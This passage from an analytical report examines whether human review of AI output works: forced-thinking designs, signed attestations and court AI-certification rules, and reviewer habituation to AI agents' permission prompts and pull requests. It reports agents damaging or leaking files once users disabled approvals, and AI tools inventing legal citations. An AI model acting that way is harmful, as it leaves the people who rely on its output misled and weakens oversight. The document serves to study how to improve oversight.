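The meal experiment did not show how often people who decide first abandon a correct answer. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), a study of diabetes management, measures this directly. Its 108 participants answered 20 questions about which meals to choose. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing an AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of six aids.

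When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer gave it up 46% of the time (94 of 203 answers). That is about as often as people who had started with a wrong answer corrected it when the AI was right (42%, or 200 of 481). Overall accuracy still rose from 65% to 68%, because the AI was right about three quarters of the time.

The face matchers were far more discerning, switching for 59% of the AI's justified corrections and 16% of its mistaken ones. They were also better at their task, getting about 88% of the pairs right before they saw any advice, compared with 65% in the diabetes study. Having a first answer seems to protect people from mistaken advice mainly when they had good grounds for that answer, so it may help experienced clerks more than new ones.

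People also did worse on the questions that the AI got wrong. Their first answers were right 42% of the time on those questions and 71% of the time on the others. As with the pairs of nurses, this overlap weakens the second check.

Two of the six aids in the last step demanded some effort. One asked people to state their own confidence and guess the AI's, and the other asked them questions about the AI's suggestion. Neither significantly improved accuracy, but simply showing the AI's confidence did. However, each aid had only 18 users, and the paper contradicts itself about whether the questions helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Some people had also stopped listening by the third attempt, including one who wrote, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase."

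### Leaving gaps and questioning plans

If general doubt is the wrong target, a design should direct people's effort to where a mistake would show. Partial explanations, which Sander de Jong and colleagues tested in 2025, are one attempt at this. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, people relied less on wrong answers when shown partial solutions than when given no explanation, but they relied on them least when shown complete solutions.

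This result is awkward for the theory behind forcing, because people who had to fill in the gap did more of the thinking yet caught fewer errors than people who saw everything. The maze experiments suggest an explanation. A drawn route that crosses a wall is easy to reject, but hiding half of the route may hide the crossing. Likewise, the clerk is better off seeing both dates with their sources than having to reconstruct one of them. It may still help to withhold the AI's conclusion, but reviewers need to see the evidence to check it.

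Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) directed people's attention to the AI's plan. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried through to the draft. Participants wrote feedback, and the researchers judged whether they had found the error or recognised that there was none.

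Before giving feedback, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in it, either by choosing from suggested answers or by writing their own. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both. The control group clicked "Proceed", so this is one of the few experiments to compare required thinking with a plain click.

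The group that questioned assumptions accepted the fewest bad drafts and rejected the fewest good ones, as you would expect if people had become better judges and not just more suspicious. But its lead in catching errors was statistically significant only against the group that imagined changes to the plan. Its lead over the group that clicked "Proceed" could have been chance. In the hospital ordering trial, by contrast, re-entry clearly worked better than a click.

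In an appendix to the paper, Ghosh and colleagues adjust for differences between participants and tasks. The assumptions group then has the lowest accuracy of all, 33%, compared with 52% for the group that clicked "Proceed". People also do better on the tasks with planted errors in this analysis, although they did worse on them in the raw results. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally counted wrong judgements as right. In that case, the assumptions prompt did best after all, perhaps by more than the raw comparison suggests. Until someone checks, the experiment is a reason to try the prompt but not to rely on it.

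Interviews with another 12 people give a better idea of how such a prompt might work. Several went back to the source documents while answering, including some who had barely looked at them before. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. The prompt led them to a step in the plan that relied on information missing from the source document. Forced provenance review is supposed to produce this sort of discovery, though a researcher was watching these people.

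Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to whether the prompts helped. Those who had to answer both prompts rated them the most helpful, but did not catch significantly more errors than other participants.

### Would professionals respond in the same way?

Almost everyone in these experiments was an amateur working online for a small payment. Buçinca and colleagues expect their results to carry over to experts, who use mental shortcuts too. The difference between doubt and judgement is a reason for more caution. The benefit probably depends on what people already know, as it did in the diagnosis experiments. An experienced clerk who has to decide first may reach a sound decision and defend it, while a trainee may have only a guess, which they will easily abandon when they see the AI's confident draft.

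Job experience doesn't always bring that skill. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who match faces for a living don't get better at it with practice or even training, although they may learn when to trust a particular AI tool.

The most relevant test so far, cited in *AI Watchdog*, is a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Unlike the rice on the plate in the meal task, a patient's history and symptoms have to be weighed, and looking at them again may not reveal whether the AI is wrong. Many sign-off decisions are closer to this kind of judgement than to the meal task.

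Online experiments also exclude some of the people an organisation most needs to reach. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 workers and excluded 49 for choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of the questions. That is a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but clerks who aren't trying are the ones who rubber-stamp, and an insurer can't drop them from its results. The published effects therefore describe people who were already making some effort.

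Workers in an experiment also have less to lose by refusing a suggestion. Nobody complained when they turned down a good meal suggestion. Both meal choosers and face matchers could win a bonus for accuracy, whereas a clerk's targets may reward speed. The meal experiment also took only 15 minutes on average, and de Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested forcing within single sessions.

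The added time would matter more at work. A 30-second wait before each of 1,000 drafts adds more than eight hours, and the clerk may not spend that time reading the file. Making the clerk decide every claim before seeing the AI's draft would take far longer, and the insurer might reasonably doubt that the AI was worth buying.

Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing engagement only in the small share of cases where it is likely to change the decision, judged by the AI's uncertainty and what is known about the reviewer. This would save time and spare reviewers much irritation, but it needs software that can predict where the AI has gone wrong. The denial of the burst pipe claim rested on a clear date and a simple comparison, and an AI that had misread the date would probably still have been confident.

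## Does signing an attestation make people check?

Forcing designs change what reviewers do before they decide, while a signature alone changes only what they say afterwards. Suppose two clerks at the insurer must both open the policy schedule before they can approve a draft, and one must also sign the statement "I have compared the dates in this decision with the policy schedule." Any difference in the errors they catch is the effect of the signature. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on the approval of AI output, so the evidence must come from related experiments and from jobs in which people routinely sign to confirm that they have checked something.

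Signing could make the clerk more careful in three ways. A clerk who expects a supervisor to ask how they reached the decision may read the schedule to have an answer. The wording may remind the clerk of a duty that is easy to forget after hundreds of drafts. Or the clerk may fear losing their job, or being sued, if the statement turns out to be false. The reminder could work even if nobody reads the attestation, but the other two effects depend on the clerk believing that somebody will.

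### Expecting to explain a decision

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people use a computer aid when they expect to have to explain their performance. Students worked on a simulated flight task with an aid that monitored the gauges and was usually right. Those told beforehand that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions less often missed events that the aid had failed to flag, and less often followed the aid when the gauges contradicted it. Having to account for response speed did not reduce these errors, which should concern any organisation that mainly measures items per hour.

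Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and it may be that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier conference paper by the same group, also ties its results to people who perceived themselves as accountable.

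Pilots already answer for their mistakes to their airline, licensing authority and passengers, so a researcher's instruction probably added little, whereas a student with nothing at stake has more room to become careful. Signing one more statement may also add little for a doctor or lawyer.

Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) helps to explain why results vary. It distinguishes process accountability (answering for how one decided) from outcome accountability (answering for how the decision turned out). Process accountability tends to make people weigh evidence more evenly, while outcome accountability is more likely to make them defend choices they have already made. People think more self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to a well-informed person whose view they don't know. If they know that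 person's view, they tend to adopt it, and if they learn only after deciding that they must explain the decision, they look for justifications.

A tick box does badly by these standards. The clerk knows in advance about having to tick it, but nobody asks how the clerk decided, and the most likely audience is a manager who wants the queue cleared. Requiring antibiotic prescribers to write reasons that their colleagues could read met the standards much better, because those colleagues were a knowledgeable audience.

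The distinction also matters for a clerk who only worries about getting caught. Let $D$ be the penalty for signing falsely. If the insurer penalises the clerk only when a bad decision comes to light, a clerk who skips a check risks an average of

$$pqD,$$

where $p$ is the prevalence of errors and $q$ is the share of them that somebody later discovers. If an auditor instead compares a share $a$ of attestations with the access log, and penalises every false one whether or not the draft was right, the clerk risks $aD$. Take a prevalence of 1%, and let 5% of errors come to light, which is roughly the share of denials that Cigna expected people to appeal. The clerk then risks $D/2{,}000$ per unchecked draft. Auditing 5% of attestations raises this to $D/20$, a hundred times as much for the same penalty. The clerk can still open the schedule without reading it, so this audit enforces only what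 the log can show.

### Signing at the top of the form

For several years, the best-known evidence that a signature could remind people of a duty was a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and four colleagues. In a laboratory experiment, people signed a declaration either before or after reporting their earnings on a mock tax form, and those who signed first cheated less. The declaration began "I declare that I carefully examined this return", so people who signed it were attesting that they had checked the form as well as that they had been honest.

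The paper also described a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Customers have a reason to understate their mileage, since driving more can raise their premium. As Collins recounts in *A default of disbelief*, those who signed at the top of the form reported driving 2,427.8 more miles per car, or about 10% more, than those who signed at the bottom. Governments began to redesign forms around the idea of signing at the top.

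All five authors later helped overturn the result. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies with 5,794 people, none of which found that signing first made people more honest. One study closely repeated the original laboratory experiment, with 1,235 people instead of 101. The original found that signing first reduced overclaiming on the task by about one standard deviation, but the repeat found almost no difference.

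Kristal and colleagues also pointed out that in the insurance data, before the experiment began, the customers who would sign at the top had an average of 59,693 miles on their cars, while the others had 75,035. Random assignment of more than 13,000 people would almost never produce a gap that large. In August 2021, the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The journal published its retraction notice on 13 September, according to a note in *Living #100* by Mazar, one of the original authors.

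The failed replication does not settle whether attestation works, because it compared signing first with signing last. Kristal and colleagues make no claim about signing compared with not signing. Two experiments included people who signed nothing, and neither found that signing at the bottom made a difference, but they were too small to rule out a modest effect. Several other laboratory studies have found that people cheated less if they had made an honesty pledge beforehand than if they had made none. A reminder of duty may therefore have some effect on honesty.

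The people in these experiments knew how many puzzles they had solved, and the insurer's customers could read their own odometers, so the declaration only had to stop them from lying. A clerk about to approve an unread draft, by contrast, doesn't know whether it is right and has to spend several minutes reading it before they can sign truthfully, and a reminder doesn't give them that time. In an experiment with an AI dashboard, telling people about the system's errors made them verify more, but telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not.

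### Foreclosure affidavits

Fear of liability ought to make people check most carefully when they sign under oath. In many American states, a lender has to go to court to take a house from someone who has stopped paying the mortgage. The lender supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan. In 2010, homeowners' lawyers questioned the people who signed these affidavits and discovered what became known as robo-signing. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes it as a small number of people signing a large number of affidavits and other legal documents.

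Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, neither Stephan nor his team verified the information in the affidavits. Even if he did nothing else for about 170 working hours a month, he would have had one to two minutes for each document. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase testified that she had no personal knowledge of the documents, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge."

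The notary's attestation also failed. Stephan was supposed to sign in front of the notary, whose stamp confirms that the signer appeared in person, but he didn't. Checking this took seconds and required no knowledge of mortgages, so difficulty can't explain why people skipped it.

Some signers could not have done the check even if they had tried. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘Robo-signers’ were no experts* reports on 150 depositions, in which many bank workers said they barely knew what a mortgage was and some could not define "affidavit". Several said they knew they were lying. A lawyer defending 3,000 homeowners collected these depositions, so they may over-represent the worst cases. But they show that people will sign false statements under oath, in bulk, when their employer expects it and nobody checks. An affidavit was likely to get close scrutiny only if a homeowner fought the case,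 so $q$ was close to zero for years.

### Lawyers who certify that they checked

American courts have since tried attestation on AI output. In May 2023, a federal court in New York asked why it should not punish lawyers whose filing cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas responded with an order on AI use three days after the news broke on 27 May, according to Judicature's *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that American judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI in filings, ranging from bans to requirements to disclose its use.

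Judges require very different things in these certificates, as Yeary's (2026) survey of the orders shows. Judge Olvera in southern Texas has parties promise at the start of a case that a person will check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Judge Cronan in New York requires the filer to have reviewed the filing personally and to describe "in detail the steps taken to verify" the authorities and facts. Cronan's requirement creates process accountability to an expert reader, because a lawyer who did nothing would have to invent the steps.

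The *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado is looser about who must do the review. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign, but they may certify that "the filer or another human" reviewed the AI's text. A lawyer can therefore vouch for a colleague's check without having seen it, much as Cottrell vouched for her staff. By contrast, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026).

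The newest rule covers a whole appeals court, the Tenth Circuit in Denver. Posted on 20 November 2026, it requires lawyers, and people representing themselves, to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can strike a filing that breaks the rule, refuse to consider the affected argument, decide the appeal against the filer or impose costs, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026).

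Critics doubt that requiring an attestation changes behaviour. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, American lawyers who sign a filing in federal court already certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts. The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that a second certificate will not deter a lawyer who ignores Rule 11. Certificates "change paperwork, not practice," according to another National Law Review article.

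The article's main evidence is a national total of more than 1,500 fabricated-citation incidents over three years. Fake citations continued after judges began issuing orders, but the total can't show that the orders failed, because lawyers were also using AI far more and many of the incidents will have come from courts with no such order.

The current count comes from a database kept by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin. By 23 November 2026, it held 2,334 cases worldwide in which a court had dealt with AI-fabricated material, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly figures for 2026 are falling:

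| Quarter of 2026 | Cases logged |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though recent cases may take time to reach the database. Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found no steady improvement across eight generations of ChatGPT up to late 2025. The version based on GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.57% of its case citations, compared with 1.23% for the best 2024 version. Their test covered older models than the ones lawyers have used for most of 2026, so both accounts could be right. Certification rules might also have helped, but the Tenth Circuit's came too late to explain any of the decline.

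No published study appears to compare the rate of fabricated citations in courts with and without a certification rule. Charlotin's database can't provide those rates, since it counts cases in which a court noticed a fabrication and doesn't record how many AI-assisted filings had none. A judge who demands certificates may also look harder for fabricated citations and so find more.

The comparison would be feasible because federal trial courts generally assign cases to judges at random, and judges in the same court often have different rules. Researchers could run filings from both groups through the same citation checker, whether or not the judge had spotted a problem. They would have to confirm the results by hand. The best automated checker Liu and colleagues tested caught 84.4% of planted errors, but only about 41% of its warnings were correct, judging by its published scores.

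A certificate may not be enough to make lawyers check citations, because it makes skipping the work riskier without reducing the work. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers said they had lacked the time to check AI-generated citations. They also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

As an alternative, the National Law Review proposes requiring lawyers to file a copy of every case they cite and having the court's software reject any citation without one. This resembles active re-entry, since nobody can download a case that doesn't exist. It would stop invented cases without relying on anyone's honesty. But a lawyer could attach a real case without reading it, and the case might not support the argument. Similarly, a clerk who has to attach the policy schedule to each approval could do so without reading it.

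### What the law asks of a human reviewer

General laws on automated decisions mostly concern who the reviewer is. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or price health insurance, but not those that handle home insurance claims. Developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

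The Act comes closest to prescribing a procedure for systems that identify people remotely by their face or another physical feature. With some exceptions, two people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it. The word "separately" suggests that the two checks should be independent, but the Sydney nurses had an explicit policy of independent double checking and almost never followed it. None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

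California's privacy regulations define meaningful involvement more exactly. They apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision about someone "without human involvement". According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, to count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

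| | A record of the check | Competence and authority | Proof that reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs of the system's use | Yes | No |
| California's definition | No | Yes | No |
| Tenth Circuit's rule | A certificate with each filing | No | No |

A business whose reviewers meet California's definition falls outside the rules on automated decisions and avoids the compliance work, according to an article in the National Law Review. The business therefore gains by declaring that its staff review and analyse every output, and a signed statement from each of them is an easy way to support that claim. To test the claim, an investigator would need to know how long each decision took and which documents the reviewer opened.

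These rules do not require evidence that human review works. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins, a British public-sector risk specialist, argues that an organisation should know whether its reviewers can catch realistic failures under their actual working conditions.

### Who takes the blame?

An attestation can also make reviewers responsible for failures they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares people who oversee automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. These people absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its makers rather than a human driver. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their control panel had led them to think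 a valve was closed, when it had received the signal to close but was stuck open.

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies assign to them, so the policies give false assurance about flawed algorithms and shift responsibility from the agency that chose the algorithm to the employee who used it.

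The insurance clerk could easily end up in this position. If the insurer allows 30 seconds per draft, the clerk cannot read every schedule, but each file will contain the clerk's signed statement that they did, and no record of the time limit. A customer who sues will find a named person who apparently lied, and the managers who set the target can cite that statement. A frightened clerk may also start sending back good drafts.

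The usual reply is that a signed record lets others find and correct mistakes, and robo-signing partly supports this. Because the affidavits carried names, homeowners' lawyers knew whom to question, and their questioning exposed a practice that reached far beyond one signer. Responsibility also extended beyond the staff to the companies. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and nearly every state over foreclosure abuses. But this came after years of false affidavits and required opponents who had lawyers and the power to compel testimony.

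Much of the useful evidence in such cases is about volume and time, which software can log without anyone signing. ProPublica's reporters could show what was happening at Cigna because its records included the average time per claim. A signature adds a specific claim that an auditor can compare with the log. The comparison is fairer to the reviewer if the log also shows how many items were waiting and how much time the employer allowed.

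The record must also refer to the right document. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found the invented cases in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version, but that the uncorrected draft was filed anyway. An attestation tied to the corrected version would have let software block the uncorrected one. Hopkins also describes AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither transcribed nor certified them. The opposing lawyers discovered this by obtaining an independent transcript, finding 39 discrepancies and contacting her.

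Ben Green proposes requiring an agency to show that its form of human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Under a similar rule, the insurer would have to test clerks at their normal pace, for instance with seeded errors, before asking any of them to sign.

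## Does forced review survive a long queue?

A forced review that works in an experiment may fail at the insurer. In the study of approval screens, each volunteer made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were unsafe. The clerk has 1,000 drafts to get through, only ten of them wrong, and another 1,000 after that. The clerk has little time for each draft, hardly ever finds an error, and gets used to approving.

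### Prompts that people stop reading

Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. A clerk who has seen "Have you checked the policy schedule?" 400 times may no longer take in the question. Programmers who use AI agents are in a similar position, because many agents ask permission before running a command or changing a file.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these prompts and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people don't always notice or admit this. One interviewee complained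 that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

This loss of attention is often called approval fatigue, but it doesn't affect every request equally. Over three quarters of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent's request involved writing or deleting files or gaining extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its prompts. That figure doesn't measure how many prompts people read, because a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless.

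Some people respond to the prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

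People rarely publish a report when nothing goes wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often approval fatigue causes harm. They do show that when prompts become too tiresome, users may turn them off and lose whatever protection they gave. The insurer's clerk probably couldn't turn off a forced review, but a manager with a backlog could.

Replacing prompts with standing rules may not help either. In an experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Yet the rules they wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than approving actions one at a time did. They also set most of the rules to "ask", which brought the prompts back.

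### Do reviewers of AI code grow less careful?

Code reviews provide a longer record of the same people at work. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague normally reviews before the program's owners accept it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents in public projects. Together they completed 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The researchers divided each person's reviews, from first to last, into ten equal steps of experience.

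| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without approving or asking for changes. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while comments per review fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

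Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would justified trust. Reviewers were right to approve more of the agents' code if it improved, or if they learned which tasks the agents did well. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and the main agents in the study all received updates during 2025.

The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The pull requests did not get smaller. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, but hardly at all with calendar date after accounting for that experience, which counts against steady improvement in the agents as the whole explanation. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall, because approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. But reviewers who were correctly learning what an agent could do would also approve more of its code as they gained experience,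 without becoming more lenient towards human-written code.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation for rising approvals, because comments fell at the same time. With justified trust, they argue, people would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a programmer who reads every line of a good pull request has little to comment on. Better code would therefore also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

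Comments have also become rarer on code that appears to be written by people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. Throughout the period, reviewers looked at about 80% of those with no trace of AI, but their comments per line fell to roughly half the level of early 2024. AI may have written some of this code, but the decline still makes it harder to attribute fewer comments to reviewers getting used to AI.

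Review delays also suggest that workload was a factor. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think that pull requests were waiting longer in a queue, because reviewers who were reading more slowly would be unlikely to leave fewer comments. Planting the same kinds of bug early and late in a person's reviews would distinguish habituation from trust, because only a habituated reviewer would start to miss them.

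Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's pull requests. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with training people to recognise their own fatigue. Neither group tested this. Moving reviewers from one AI agent to another would probably achieve little. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, the approval rate rose by about nine percentage points for each of three agents, although these estimates are based on few reviewers.

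### What gives way when output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, usually a sign that something had gone wrong, did not rise.

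This looks like evidence that reviewers can cope with a much longer queue. But the company's reviewers did not do the same job on twice as much code:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that drew a person's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. The company seems to have had a fixed capacity for close review, which it spread over much more code.

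The steady rate of reversals therefore doesn't show that human review remained effective. AI reviewers may have caught the mistakes that people no longer looked for, or human review may never have prevented many reversals. He et al. also point out that the reversal rate doesn't capture defects that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain. They estimate that developers' bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

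One result counts against the idea that reviewers approve AI-written code without checking it. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance. The company's labelling system could have affected this comparison, and the AI-written pull requests may have been harder in ways their size didn't show.

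Pharmacists also have to choose between getting through the queue and looking closely. *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* (Shao, Chan and colleagues, 2020) examined two large Taiwanese hospitals from 2012 to 2018, where pharmacists dispensed drugs and suggested corrections when a prescription looked wrong. They handled an average of 52 prescriptions each per working day, and each additional prescription was associated with about 2% fewer suggestions per prescription. For problems that the hospital's software had already flagged, the drop was about 4%, so an alert did not guarantee that a busy pharmacist would act.

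The figures for dispensing errors, such as handing out the wrong drug, are mixed. Each additional daily prescription was associated with about 3% fewer recorded errors from 2012 to 2015, but about 1% more from 2016 to 2018. Heavier workloads are unlikely to have made pharmacists more accurate in the earlier years, but pharmacists reported these errors themselves, and busy ones may have reported fewer. The two hospitals used the same reporting system, yet one recorded 13 errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other only one, which also suggests that many errors went unrecorded.

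Busy pharmacists may also have made suggestions without logging them, although the hospitals paid up to about $3.30 for each one logged. The hospitals were upgrading their software during these years too, so the 2% doesn't isolate the effect of workload.

The pattern is still plausible, because a pharmacist must dispense the drug but can skip the suggestion when time is short. Forced provenance review is meant to make the check impossible to skip. But if the insurer adds the requirement and keeps the same target for drafts per hour, the clerk can only meet the target by doing the check badly.

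### Errors that almost never turn up

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches of mammograms, X-rayed luggage and road scenes.

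*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before they reported one. Their criterion, $c$, rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity, $d'$, which measures how well they could tell targets from other things, did not reliably change. There was no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

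The true effect may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and the researchers had usable data for fewer than half the comparisons they wanted to include. A shift in the same direction would make the clerk approve more often when in doubt. If nearly every draft in the past month was right, an odd-looking lapse date probably has an innocent explanation.

Reviewing a claim differs from searching an image, though, and the effect depends on what people learn about their mistakes. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. In some tasks, including matching unfamiliar faces, it appeared only with such feedback. When people sort things into categories without feedback, they sometimes do the opposite and start to count more things as targets. The clerk rarely finds out that an approved draft was bad, which might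 limit the effect. But a manager or customer is likely to complain when the clerk delays a good one, and this one-sided feedback would encourage the clerk to approve.

Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several of them:

- Software used an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. They searched no more thoroughly and missed just as many rare targets.
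- An enforced delay before people could answer did not eliminate the effect.
- Filming people improved their detection in general, but rare targets remained as much harder to find as before.
- Asking people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether there was one, eliminated the effect. It returned when they then had to decide whether that item really was the target.

The eye-tracker result is a reason for caution about forced provenance review, since the software did much the same thing by pointing people to evidence they hadn't examined. The last result suggests that a clerk required to name the most doubtful fact in each draft might pick the right one and still decide it was probably fine.

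Lapses of attention could also explain some misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. If mind wandering is the main cause, typing a date might restore the clerk's attention better than clicking a box, at least until the typing became automatic.

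### A queue of 1,000 drafts

The rates Hossain and colleagues measured give a rough idea of what closer review would cost the insurer. The table applies them to three of the screens: the ordinary prompt, one with the user's restriction and a full log of the agent's steps, and one that connected the same facts in a single statement.

| 1,000 drafts, ten wrong | Ordinary prompt | Full log | Facts joined up |
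|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.5 hours | 10.7 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Wrong drafts caught | 4.5 | 6.75 | 7.6 |
| Good drafts refused | 83 | 124 | 140 |
| Extra time per extra error caught | | 2.75 hours | 1.5 hours |

Prevalence largely determines the cost. If a procedure adds $\Delta t$ to the time per draft and raises the error-catch rate by $\Delta E$, the time spent for each extra error caught is

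$$\frac{\Delta t}{p\,\Delta E}.$$

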